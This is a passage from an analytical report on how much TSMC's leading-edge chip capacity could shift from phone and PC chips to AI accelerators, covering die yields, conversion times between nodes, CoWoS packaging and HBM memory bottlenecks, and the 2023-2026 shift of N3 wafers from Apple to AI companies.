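If AI's starting share of capacity is 12%, Epoch AI's figure, the shift would add more to growth than new factories and better chips combined, which add about 1.55× a year on Dean's assumptions. If the starting share is 60%, the shift would add 1.14× a year on N3, about as much as Dean expected from new factories. At 86%, it would add almost nothing.

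The 90% maximum makes more sense for all leading-edge nodes together than for N3 alone. People will keep buying phones and PCs, which need advanced chips, but those chips don't have to be made on N3. If phone makers all moved to N2, AI could in principle take 100% of N3. AI's share of N3 could then grow 1.16× from 86%, instead of 1.05×, which is still small.

The table also gives a rough idea of how long reallocation could sustain the recent trend. AI compute production has been growing 2.5× a year, and Dean's assumptions for factories and chip design account for 1.55× of that. For reallocation to supply the rest, AI's share would need to grow about 1.6× a year. At that rate, it would rise from 35% to 90% in two years, or from 25% to 90% in a little under three. Faster growth in wafer production would let reallocation sustain the trend for longer.

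### Why N3 and all leading-edge nodes give different answers

SemiAnalysis' estimates for 2026 give a headroom of 1.5× on N3 alone and 2.6× on N3 and N5 together. The combined figure is higher because AI's share of N5 is much lower.

N5 lines were making about 192,000 wafers a month in late 2025, or 2.3 million a year. If AI gets 15–25% of those wafers, raising its share to 90% would give it another 1.5 to 1.7 million a year. Raising AI's share of N3 wafers from 60% to 90% would add only about 0.6 million. So most of the wafers that AI could still take over are on N5, the older node, although discussion of the shortage is mainly about N3.

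A chip design only works on the process it was designed for, so TSMC can't make Rubins on an N5 line. N3 headroom therefore limits how many more of the newest accelerators TSMC could make, while the combined figure also includes capacity for older designs such as Blackwell. Blackwells are still very useful, and Nvidia could use extra N5 wafers to make more of them without waiting for a new design.

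An N5 wafer provides about 0.6 times as much computing power as an N3 wafer, using Dean's figure of a 1.7× performance gain from moving to N3. Adjusting for this reduces the combined headroom from 2.6× to about 2.2× if SemiAnalysis is right about N3, and from 3.6× to about 3.3× if TrendForce is. N5 could still add the equivalent of 0.9 to 1 million N3 wafers, which is more than what remains on N3.

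But N5 capacity may be harder to get. TSMC is converting N5 tools to N3, which leaves less N5 capacity to divert, and some N5 wafers go into network equipment and servers that AI data centres need.

N2 was of little use to AI companies in 2026. Patel said in March that it was then suitable only for mobile chips, with AMD an exception, and that moving an AI chip to a new node takes more than a year of design work. Including N2 in the total increases the headroom, but AI companies can probably use the N2 portion only from about 2027.

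### TSMC's new capacity

TSMC plans to add many more wafers than phones use on N3. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, TSMC said in May 2026 that it would increase its N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would multiply that capacity by 2.9 over two years.

The number of extra wafers depends on the starting point, which the announcement left unclear. TSMC's reported target for N2 was 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If the 70% annual growth starts from this figure, capacity will reach 289,000 a month two years later, an increase of about 2.3 million wafers a year. TSMC may instead have meant the average over 2026, which was nearer 50,000 a month if production rose steadily from almost nothing. In that case, the increase will be about 1.1 million wafers a year. Either way, the increase is at least two and a half times the 437,000 N3 wafers that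 phones take.

If capacity at the newest nodes grows 70% a year, leading-edge capacity as a whole grows much more slowly. Capacity at the end of 2026 is 192,000 wafers a month for N5, 180,000 for N3 and 100,000 for N2, or 472,000 in total. If only N2 and A16 grow, by 70% a year, the total rises 15% in the first year and 22% in the second. New N3 factories will add some capacity. For example, TSMC has upgraded its plans for a second factory in Japan to N3. But SemiAnalysis expects a lack of cleanroom space to keep supply below demand for about two years from March 2026. Meanwhile, TSMC is moving some process steps from N3 lines to other factories, and SemiAnalysis expected it to run N3 at more than 100% of its rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

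These rates are lower than recent ones. TSMC sold 53% more N3 and N5 wafers in 2025 than in 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly counts, but much of that growth happened during 2024. From the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, sales rose only 30%, and part of that may have come from filling idle lines, which TSMC can't do again now that its N3 lines are full.

New capacity can raise AI's share of wafers without taking any from phones, PCs or other products. Based on SemiAnalysis' estimate for N3, AI has about 130,000 of the 472,000 monthly wafers. If it got all of the extra 189,000 N2 and A16 wafers by the end of 2028, it would have about 320,000 a month, which is 2.5 times as many and 48% of the new total.

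AI companies won't get all the new N2 wafers directly. Patel expects Apple to have close to half of N2 and A16 capacity in 2027, and a much smaller share later. But this matters little as long as phone makers don't need more wafers in total, because moving their chips to N2 frees N3 capacity for AI chips. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reported in July that phone chip designers were already moving their flagship processors to N2, partly because the N3 lines were heavily booked.

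Shortages on N2 could slow this down. *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* (Liu, September 2026) suggested that phone chip designers might have to keep some products on older nodes through 2027. Those products would still use N3 wafers that SemiAnalysis expected to go to AI by then.

### Do phones and PCs have any capacity left to give?

In the March 2026 interview, Patel said the phone and PC industries had no more capacity to shift to AI. The same week, SemiAnalysis published its scenarios for shifting up to 25% of phone wafers and called phones the most likely source of extra N3 capacity.

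Taken literally, Patel's statement is wrong. Phones alone used 437,000 N3 wafers, and most N5 wafers went to products other than accelerators. Patel based the claim on Nvidia having become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix, but a company can be the largest customer with well under half of the output. Later in the interview, Patel also described how TSMC might give Apple slightly less N2 capacity than it orders, which implies that Apple still has capacity to give up.

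One better argument, for a weaker version of the claim, is that customers had already booked the year's wafers. Patel says that when Google asked for more, TSMC replied that it could perhaps find another 5–10% for 2026 and would otherwise work on 2027. Nvidia had ordered earlier, and some of its orders can't be cancelled. So TSMC may have had very little capacity it could move at short notice, even though AI's share was far from its maximum.

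A fall in phone sales may also free a smaller share of leading-edge wafers than the percentage fall in sales. Patel thought phone sales might drop from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, and to 500–600 million in 2027, as memory prices rose. SemiAnalysis' article forecast a much smaller fall, in the low double digits in percentage terms. In either case, Patel expects cheap and mid-range phones to account for most of the decline. Phone makers use N3 chips mainly in expensive models, such as recent iPhones and phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite. If sales of those models hold up, a 25% fall in total phone sales would free much less than 25% of the phone industry's N3 wafers.

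The 5% scenario is therefore more plausible for 2026 than the 25% one, unless TSMC cuts phone makers' orders against their will. The diverted share could also fall in between. Patel says Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needs and cut the order back during the year. If TSMC withheld 10% of every phone maker's order, AI companies would get about 44,000 N3 wafers, enough for 0.8 GW of Rubin chips.

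Patel may also have been thinking of much larger amounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants 52 GW of new compute a year by 2030, according to the interview. All the N3 wafers that phones used in 2026 would supply about 8 GW a year, or 15% of that. This would be a small addition for someone planning on that scale, but it is about 40% of the 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

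Patel's claim could become nearly true of N3 in 2027. If phones had given up all their N3 wafers in 2026, AI's share of N3 would have risen from 60% to about 83%, slightly below the 86% that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2027. By then, AI companies that want more wafers from existing lines would have to get them mainly from N5, or from N2 once they have chips designed for it.

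## What it takes to make AI chips on phone and PC production lines

A TSMC line that makes phone processors on the N3 process can make N3 accelerators with the same machines. TSMC has to change the masks, and the first extra accelerators ship roughly 5 to 7 months after it starts the new wafers. Converting an N5 line to N3 reportedly adds 6 to 12 months. But a wafer yields far fewer accelerators than phone chips, and each accelerator also needs CoWoS packaging and HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. In 2025 AI companies already used more than 90% of the supply of both, so extra processor wafers alone would have added very little AI compute.

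### Changing products within a node

Each chip design needs its own set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern for each layer, and a set for an N3 chip has dozens. The same machines can make phone processors or AI accelerators. A lithography machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, and the largest rectangle it can expose fits eight phone processors or one big accelerator die, so a line can process about as many accelerator wafers in a month as phone wafers.

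If an accelerator is already in production, TSMC has the masks and knows how to make the chip. It only has to start more wafers with those masks and fewer with the phone chip's. Half-finished phone wafers can't be switched, because they already have phone circuits on them.

The design also has to match the node variant. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, Amazon's Trainium3 uses N3P, and Nvidia's Rubin uses a version called 3NP. According to SemiAnalysis, the original variant, N3B, needs many more EUV layers than N3E. A line limited by its EUV machines could therefore make somewhat more wafers after switching from N3B to N3E.

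A company without an N3 accelerator has to design one first. In TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Wei said that customers take one to two years to complete a new product design. Therefore, only companies that already had N3 accelerators, mainly Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, could use N3 wafers quickly in 2026.

### Converting a line from N5 to N3

Moving capacity between nodes means changing some of the machines. Wei said on the same call that N7, N5, N3 and even N2 share about 85% to 90% of their tools. He said conversion was "not free" but was much easier for TSMC because it groups its factories in large clusters. At the time, TSMC was using N7 capacity to support N5 while converting N5 capacity to N3.

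TSMC does not seem to have said publicly how long a conversion takes, but the usual figure in the press is 6 to 12 months. Saleem, in *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines*, cites a Taiwanese publication for that figure and for the estimate that 80% to 90% of the 4 nm equipment is reusable. Kindig (2026), in *Nvidia and Google Are Crowding TSMC's N3 Node*, gives the same range but may be repeating earlier reports. The newsletter Global Semi Research describes a project at TSMC's Fab 15B to add 25,000 N3 wafers a month within a year, which is consistent with the upper end of the range, by fitting N3 equipment into part of a factory that made 5, 6 and 7 nm chips. The added wafers would be about 14% of the 180,000 a month that TSMC reportedly expected from N3 by the end of 2026.

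Conversion has been gradual. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was still converting N5 tools in Tainan, and 张 reports that it was still doing so in October 2026, although an analyst on the July 2025 call thought TSMC had nearly finished converting N5 lines. Wei also said TSMC had not historically added capacity to a node after reaching its target. Conversion was therefore one of the few ways to get more N3 wafers before TSMC decided to build more N3 factories.

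Whether converting an N5 line increases AI compute depends on what the line would otherwise make. In the case Saleem describes, makers of cheap and mid-range phones had cut their 4 nm orders by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, so the conversion used lines that were going idle and displaced little output.

A busy N5 line is different, because it could make Blackwells during the months that conversion takes. An N3 wafer provides about 1.7 times as much computing power as an N5 wafer. Suppose a line stops completely for *T* months and then makes as many N3 wafers a month as it used to make N5 wafers. Its total output of AI compute catches up with that of an unconverted line at time *t*, when:

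**1.7 × (t − T) = t, so t ≈ 2.4 × T**

The converted line catches up after about 15 months if the conversion takes six months, and after 29 months if it takes twelve. TSMC probably converts a line in stages, which would shorten the wait, but newer nodes need more processing per wafer, so the converted line may make fewer wafers than before. To get the most AI compute within a year, it would be better to keep the N5 line's existing machines and switch them from phone chips to Blackwells.

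### Which of the newer nodes suit both kinds of chip

Phone makers and AI companies can both use N2 and its improved version, N2P. Wei said in July 2025 that TSMC usually starts a new node with phone chips, but that N2 would have both phone and high-performance computing customers from the start.

A16 is much less suitable for phones. Most chips have their power and signal wires on the same side of the silicon. A16 moves the power wires to the back, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC says this design works best for high-performance chips with complex signal routes and dense power delivery. Compared with N2P, A16 runs 8% to 10% faster at the same power, or uses 15% to 20% less power at the same speed, and fits in 7% to 10% more transistors.

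| Process | Volume production | Phone and PC chips | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| N2P | Second half of 2026 (planned) | Yes | Yes |
| A16 | Second half of 2026 (planned) | Phones expected to skip it | Yes |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | Yes | Yes |
| A12, A14 with power wires on the back | 2029 (planned) | Probably few | Yes |

*The N2P and A16 dates are from July 2025, and the A14 and A12 dates from July 2026.*

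If phones skip A16, AI companies can't gain A16 wafers by outbidding phone makers, because phone makers won't have any. AI companies could still take N2 and N2P wafers from them. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67% of A14, so that node would create a new supply of phone wafers from 2028. They say TSMC is designing A14 for both phones and data-centre chips from the beginning, with a separate data-centre version that puts the power wires on the back.

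### Fewer and larger dies

An accelerator die can be eight times as large as a phone processor, but a wafer gives about twenty times fewer working ones. Part of the difference comes from the shape of the wafer. Large rectangles waste more of a round disc's edge than small ones do. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

**dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and *A* is the die's area in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a die of 100 mm², this gives 707 − 67 = 640 dies. For one of 800 mm², it gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies.

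Defects cause the rest of the difference. A speck of dust or a flaw in a layer can ruin the die it lands on, and a large die is more likely to catch one. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the probability that a die has none is:

**yield = e^(−A × D)**

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 100 mm² die has an average of 0.1 defects and an 800 mm² die has 0.8.

| | 100 mm² phone die | 800 mm² accelerator die |
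|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 640 | 65 |
| Yield | 90% | 45% |
| Working dies per wafer | about 580 | about 29 |
| Share of the wafer's area in working dies | 82% | 33% |

So a wafer diverted from phones to accelerators gives only about 40% as much working silicon, if every defect ruins a die.

The assumed defect density is reasonable for N3. Kundojjala and colleagues put TSMC's N3 yield above 80% for a 150 mm² die, which under the same formula means fewer than 0.15 defects per square centimetre. At 0.15, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 30%. But real defects tend to cluster, so more dies are free of defects than the formula predicts, especially when the dies are large.

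The formula also explains why phone chips have usually come first on a new node. If a new process has 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 61% of 100 mm² dies work, but fewer than 2% of 800 mm² dies do. Phone makers can sell chips from such a line while TSMC learns to reduce defects. By the time AI companies want the line, the process is usually good enough for large dies.

Designers can also rescue many imperfect accelerator dies. Most of an AI chip consists of many copies of the same computing unit, and a company can switch off a faulty unit and sell the rest. Suppose that 80% of the die consists of such units and that the design can lose one of them. The dies that work are then those with no defects, plus the 80% of single-defect dies where the defect hits a spare unit:

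**0.45 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.74**

A design that could lose two units would yield 83%. The 80% figure is illustrative, but the results fall within the 50% to 85% that Epoch AI considers typical at advanced nodes. Salvage raises the number of usable accelerator dies on the wafer from 29 to between 48 and 54.

At these yields, an accelerator with two large dies uses roughly as much wafer capacity as 42 phone processors, or 25 if designers can salvage dies by switching off one faulty unit. SemiAnalysis' estimate of 6.4 Rubins per wafer implies about 90 phone processors per Rubin. Saleem says phone makers cut orders for 15 to 20 million chips. This is roughly 700 chips per wafer, which is consistent with phone dies of 80 to 90 mm². The same capacity would make 300,000 to 400,000 Blackwells at 14 per wafer.

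### From wafer to shipped accelerator

Epoch AI allows 16 weeks between making an accelerator's dies and shipping it, with packaging about halfway through. That leaves TSMC about two months between making a die and packaging it, which is far too short to add packaging capacity. The HBM also has to be ready by the time of packaging, so both packaging capacity and memory have to be reserved before the diverted wafers come out of the factory.

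The wafer has already spent a long time in the factory by this point. In 2022, SemiAnalysis quoted Wei as saying that mass production of N3 would begin in the second half of that year but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers take time to process. Epoch's two analyses assume that another 10 to 16 weeks pass between processing and shipment. If processing takes about three months, a chip would ship five to seven months after its wafer enters production.

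| Source of the extra wafers | Work before the first wafer starts | Time until the first extra accelerators ship |
|---|---|---|
| N3 phone wafers, for an accelerator already on N3 | Very little | 5–7 months |
| N5 line converted to N3 | 6–12 months of conversion | 11–19 months |
| N2 phone wafers, for an accelerator with no N2 design yet | 1–2 years of design | 17–31 months |
| New factory | 2–3 years of construction | 29–43 months |

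These times are for the first chips, and full production comes later. Companies can also do some of the work early. For example, an AI company can design an N2 accelerator before it knows how many wafers it will get, so the third route may look much quicker to outsiders.

Even by the quickest route, phone wafers that TSMC diverts after July mostly add to the next year's supply of accelerators.

### Why extra wafers may not mean extra accelerators

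A finished accelerator needs processor dies, a place on a packaging line and HBM. A company that runs out of one can't make up for it with more of another. Output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

**accelerators = minimum of (processor dies ÷ dies per accelerator, packaging places, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)**

Epoch AI estimated what share of each input's supply the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025. Dividing 100% by each share gives the maximum factor by which accelerator output could have grown if these designers had taken the entire supply of that input.

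| Input | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Largest possible increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, N3 and N5 | about 12% | 8.3× |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | less than 1.11× |
| HBM, by value | over 90% | less than 1.11× |

If TSMC had offered AI companies every phone and PC wafer in 2025, the companies could have used only enough of them to make about 11% more accelerators. Processor wafers had a headroom of 7.5, but nobody could have used most of it that year.

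But a high share doesn't prove that an input was scarce. HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so AI companies would take most of the supply even if it were plentiful. Epoch AI's CoWoS figure is fairly good evidence of scarcity because it compares use with TSMC's estimated capacity, including any idle capacity. Its HBM figure is weaker evidence because it compares use with the size of the market, which the memory maker Micron put at $35 billion in 2025. US export controls also caused part of the rise in the HBM share. Epoch reports that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the controls closed that market.

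The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence of an HBM shortage. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines in them. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Processor wafers were easier to get than packaging and memory because AI companies could outbid other wafer buyers, while packaging and memory had almost no other buyers to outbid. AI companies could afford higher wafer prices because the processor is a small part of an AI chip's cost. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on chip components.

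### How far packaging had eased by 2026

CoWoS places the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. Epoch AI identifies this step as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded quickly. According to benchmarks Epoch collected, its capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. In Epoch's full dataset, the four designers account for 80% to 85% of CoWoS supply after this expansion, which leaves enough slack for output to rise by about a fifth.

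Accounts disagree about how tight packaging still was in 2026. On TSMC's January call, managers said the company's wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese transcript and summary. They were answering a question about electricity, so they may not have been comparing wafers with packaging. In March, SemiAnalysis described CoWoS as tight but easing and N3 wafers as the main constraint. But in July, Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth.

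Demand may have risen between March and July, but the two views are also more compatible than they look. SemiAnalysis says TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects to have, since packaging lines are useless without chips to package. Packaging capacity can therefore be roughly sufficient for the planned wafers but not for any more. Wafers diverted from phones would come on top of the plan, so there would be no capacity to package them.

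Diverting phone chip capacity wouldn't free up packaging suitable for AI chips either. Apple's phone processors use InFO, another TSMC process, which stacks ordinary memory directly on top of the processor to keep the phone thin. Kundojjala and colleagues say Apple and Nvidia use different packaging lines, but expect some competition as Apple adopts more complex packages for its largest Mac chips.

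Other companies can do some of the packaging. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC has sent CoWoS work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and that Amkor packaged H200s for Nvidia to sell in China. Google and Amazon are also starting to use EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. In July, Wei welcomed more packaging elsewhere because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

TSMC's packaging capacity might be able to absorb a modest diversion. The 25% scenario from the previous section gives about 0.7 million extra Rubins, which would need 70,000 CoWoS wafers if each wafer holds ten. Epoch estimates that TSMC had about 0.6 million CoWoS wafers for 2025's accelerators, and 1.6-fold growth would bring this to almost a million in 2026. The extra Rubins would then take about 7% of the year's capacity, an amount that outside firms might be able to supply. Diverting all the phone N3 wafers would take nearly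 30% of packaging capacity, which seems much harder to find at short notice.

Larger packages make the problem worse because fewer fit on each wafer. 张 reports that Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest die a lithography machine can print, and developing versions 9 and 14 times that die's size. By area alone, a 300 mm wafer fits at most 16 packages of the current size, 9 of the 9-times version or 5 of the 14-times version. Each larger package holds more silicon, so computing power per CoWoS wafer doesn't fall in proportion to the number of packages, but a forecast based on packaging wafers can easily overestimate the number of accelerators.

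Packaging also sets a speed limit on reallocation. If each wafer of accelerator dies needs a fixed amount of packaging, AI's share of wafers can grow only as fast as:

**growth in AI share = growth in packaging ÷ growth in leading-edge wafers**

TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew about 2.2× a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. If it kept growing at that rate while wafer supply grew 1.15× a year, AI's share could rise 1.9× a year, close to the rate needed to go from 12% to 90% in three years. If packaging grew 1.6× a year, as the benchmarks suggest for 2026, the share could rise only 1.4× a year. Going from 12% to 90% would then take about six years, and going from 25% to 90% about four. These estimates assume TSMC does all the packaging, and outside firms could shorten the times considerably.

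### Turning phone and PC memory into HBM

Memory makers face a similar choice between consumers and AI. Phones, PCs and servers use DRAM, a computer's working memory. AI chips use HBM, a stack of DRAM dies with many more connections. The same companies make both, so they can start more wafers for HBM and fewer for ordinary DRAM.

SemiAnalysis calculated that a 25% fall in phone and PC sales would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of memory in 2026. This is 7% of all DRAM demand but nearly 80% of HBM demand, so it would seem to solve most of the HBM shortage.

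It would not, because a wafer holds far fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, nearly four times for the new HBM4 generation, and more again for the next one. The extra HBM that the freed wafers can provide is therefore:

**extra HBM = freed ordinary bits ÷ wafer capacity needed per HBM bit, relative to ordinary DRAM**

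For a 25% cut, the figure is a third of just under 80%, or about 27% of the year's HBM demand.

| Cut in consumer devices | Bits freed, as a share of HBM demand | Extra HBM at 3× the wafer capacity | Extra HBM at 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 32% | 11% | 8% |
| 25% | just under 80% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | just under 160% | 53% | 40% |

Even these amounts assume that all the freed capacity becomes HBM. SemiAnalysis expects shipments of consumer devices to fall 10% to 15% in 2026 and thinks memory makers have already planned for it. Only a larger fall would free wafers that AI companies aren't already counting on. If shipments fell 25%, roughly half of the freed bits would be beyond what those companies already expect.

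Memory makers also had less reason to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM in 2026 than before. HBM used to be more profitable, but by March the shortage had pushed ordinary DRAM's profit margins close to those in existing HBM contracts, or above them. SemiAnalysis concludes that AI companies would have to pay more for extra HBM, and that the higher prices would appear mainly in 2027 contracts. HBM supply is also lower because Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and memory makers struggle to reach this speed with acceptable yields.

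AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Each of Nvidia's Vera processors comes with 1,536 GB, three times as much as its predecessor, and serves two Rubin GPUs. That is 768 GB per GPU, compared with 288 GB of HBM. The memory and processor shortages also overlap slightly, since TSMC says its N3 customers include makers of HBM base dies, the chips at the bottom of each memory stack.

We can use these figures to check whether a fall in consumer sales would free enough memory for the processors. Suppose again that TSMC diverts 25% of the phone N3 wafers and makes 0.7 million Rubins. The Rubins need about 1,600 million gigabits of HBM. HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so this uses as much capacity as 6,500 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM. The servers need another 4,300 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM, which brings the total to the equivalent of about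 10,800 million.

A 25% cut in consumer devices frees two and a half times as much memory. Subtracting the 10% to 15% fall that memory makers had already planned for leaves 11 to 17 billion gigabits, just enough for the extra Rubins. But if each diverted wafer made 14 Rubins instead of SemiAnalysis's 6.4, the Rubins would need about 23 billion gigabits, and memory would run out before processors did.

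## Shifts of capacity observed from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Apple used nearly all of TSMC's N3 wafers. By 2026, AI chips accounted for between a third and 60% of them, and almost all of the increase came in a single year. But phone makers lost far less capacity than AI companies gained, because TSMC made more N3 wafers and Apple moved its newest chips to N2 as planned. The shift is therefore good evidence of how quickly AI companies can fill new or vacated capacity, but weaker evidence of how quickly TSMC could take wafers from phone makers that still want them.

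### How N3 went from Apple to AI

Kundojjala and colleagues put Apple's share of N3 at close to 100% when the node launched. According to SemiAnalysis, the first variant, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered, so wider adoption came only with the cheaper N3E. Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel then brought phone and PC chips to the node. Fab 18, TSMC's main leading-edge site, had 4 customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025.

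Accounts of Apple's share of N3 in 2025 differ. In the March 2026 interview, Patel said Apple had the vast majority of N3 "last year", but later described its share of the node as half. Spending figures fit the lower number better. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that wafers for Apple's main phone, tablet and Mac processors accounted for $14.6 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's wafer count and price imply that TSMC earned about $25.6 billion from N3 that year. Apple's share of N3 revenue would have been 57% if all those wafers were N3, but it was probably lower because some were probably N5.

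| Year | Apple's share of N3 | AI's share of N3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Near 100% at launch | Little or none |
| 2025 | At most about 57% | About 5% |
| 2026 | No published estimate | 36% to just under 60% |
| 2027 (forecast) | No published estimate | 86% |

Forecasts for 2027 changed quickly. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to overtake Apple on N3 by the last quarter of 2027. In an interview he conducted two months later, Dwarkesh Patel cited figures from the same firm that put Nvidia's share of N3 in 2027 at around 70% or more. Nvidia's orders may have grown substantially in between, but a forecast that changes this much in two months needs a wide margin of error.

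### Whether phone makers lost wafers

A smaller share of N3 can still mean as many wafers, or more, if total output grows. TSMC sold about 1.28 million N3 wafers in 2025 by Epoch AI's count, and its lines could make about 1.9 million in 2026. The table splits both totals between AI and other uses, using the published AI shares.

| N3 wafers, millions | 2025 | 2026, TrendForce's share | 2026, SemiAnalysis' share |
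|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.06 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| All other users | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Total | 1.28 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

By TrendForce's estimates, AI companies took all the growth in N3 and other users lost nothing. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that other users lost 0.46 million wafers, or 38% of what they had, although more than half of AI's gain still came from growth in total N3 wafers. That loss is probably somewhat overstated, because SemiAnalysis counts host processors and networking chips as AI in 2026, while the 5% figure for 2025 may cover only accelerators.

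Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell substantially from 2023 to 2025, even though revenue from phone chips rose each year. According to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026), phone-chip revenue grew 23% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, or 37% over the two years. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew 2.3-fold over the same period.

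The pattern continued in 2026. The figures below combine the percentages TSMC gave in April and July with those 张 reported from the October call.

| Period | Total revenue | High-performance computing | Phones | Phones' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average quarter | $30.5bn | $17.7bn | $8.8bn | 29% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | $21.9bn | $9.3bn | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | $26.5bn | $8.8bn | 22% |
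| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | $31.8bn | $9.8bn | 21% |

Phones' share fell by eight percentage points, but phone revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 11% above the 2025 average. Some of that increase came from higher prices. Culpium's sources say Wei told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest price rise in years, and N2 wafers presumably cost more than N3 wafers. The number of phone wafers may therefore have stayed flat or fallen slightly. PCs aren't listed separately in the table because TSMC counts PC processors as high-performance computing.

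### Three reasons for phone makers to use fewer N3 wafers

AI's share of N3 rises whether phone makers leave the node on schedule, lose wafers to AI companies, or cut orders because phones aren't selling. These causes have different effects elsewhere, so we can roughly tell them apart.

| Cause | Phone makers' N3 wafers | Phone makers' N2 wafers | Orders TSMC can't fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned move to N2 | Fall | Rise | No change |
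| AI companies win the wafers | Fall | No change, or a hurried rise | Rise |
| Weak phone sales | Fall | No change or fall | Fall |

**The planned move to N2.** Apple has led almost every new TSMC node since 2014, including N2. Kundojjala and colleagues say that TSMC used to know Apple's orders three years in advance. TSMC could therefore foresee that Apple would free up N3 capacity, and AI companies could plan to use it. AI accelerators have mostly stayed one node behind phones. Nvidia, for example, built Hopper and Blackwell on N5 while Apple was moving to N3.

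TSMC's revenue gives a rough estimate of how many wafers this move involved. N2 brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, or at most $4.9 billion in total. If an N2 wafer costs at least as much as an N3 wafer, about $20,000, TSMC had sold no more than 250,000 N2 wafers by the end of September. If fourth-quarter sales match the third quarter's, the total for the year is about 430,000 wafers, or about 300,000 if each costs $30,000.

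Patel says that Apple had most of N2 in 2026. Apple therefore had between 0.15 million and 0.43 million N2 wafers. That is a third to nearly all of the 0.46 million N3 wafers that other users lost, according to SemiAnalysis' figures. Fourth-quarter sales could be higher than assumed here, since TSMC was increasing N2 production steeply.

Third-quarter revenue also fits this explanation. N2 revenue rose by about $2.5 billion from the previous quarter, while phone revenue rose by only $1 billion. If phone chips accounted for most of the N2 increase, phone makers must have spent less on older nodes.

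**Wafers that phone makers wanted but AI companies got** make up at most the remaining 0.3 million. Several reports describe pressure on phone makers, but no one has published a count of the orders TSMC turned down. Culpium's sources say that Apple now has to fight for capacity and that its designs no longer have a guaranteed place in TSMC's factories. Patel says that TSMC is squeezing Apple out "a little bit" and that Apple is talking to other manufacturers.

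SemiAnalysis expects the N3 shortage to worsen in 2027, leaving phone and PC chips still on N3 without all the wafers they need. Their makers could then sell older products for longer or go straight to N2. SemiAnalysis thinks the shortage was already speeding up the move to N2 in 2026, so part of what looks like a planned move is displacement.

Apple could also respond by moving some chip production to another manufacturer. Kundojjala and colleagues consider Intel's 18A-P process a plausible option for basic Mac processors. They calculate that moving 20% of the wafers for those processors, or 35,000 wafers, would bring Intel $630 million at $18,000 a wafer. TSMC could then supply a similar number of wafers to AI companies without Apple selling fewer Macs. The gain would be small compared with AI's growth on N3, and Apple would first have to qualify Intel's process.

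**Expensive memory weakened demand.** In March 2026, phone makers were still placing orders on the assumption that sales would grow by a few per cent that year. Memory then became much more expensive. The market-research firm IDC now expects phone and PC shipments to fall about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Patel had thought phone sales might fall by more than a quarter in 2026, about twice the decline IDC forecasts.

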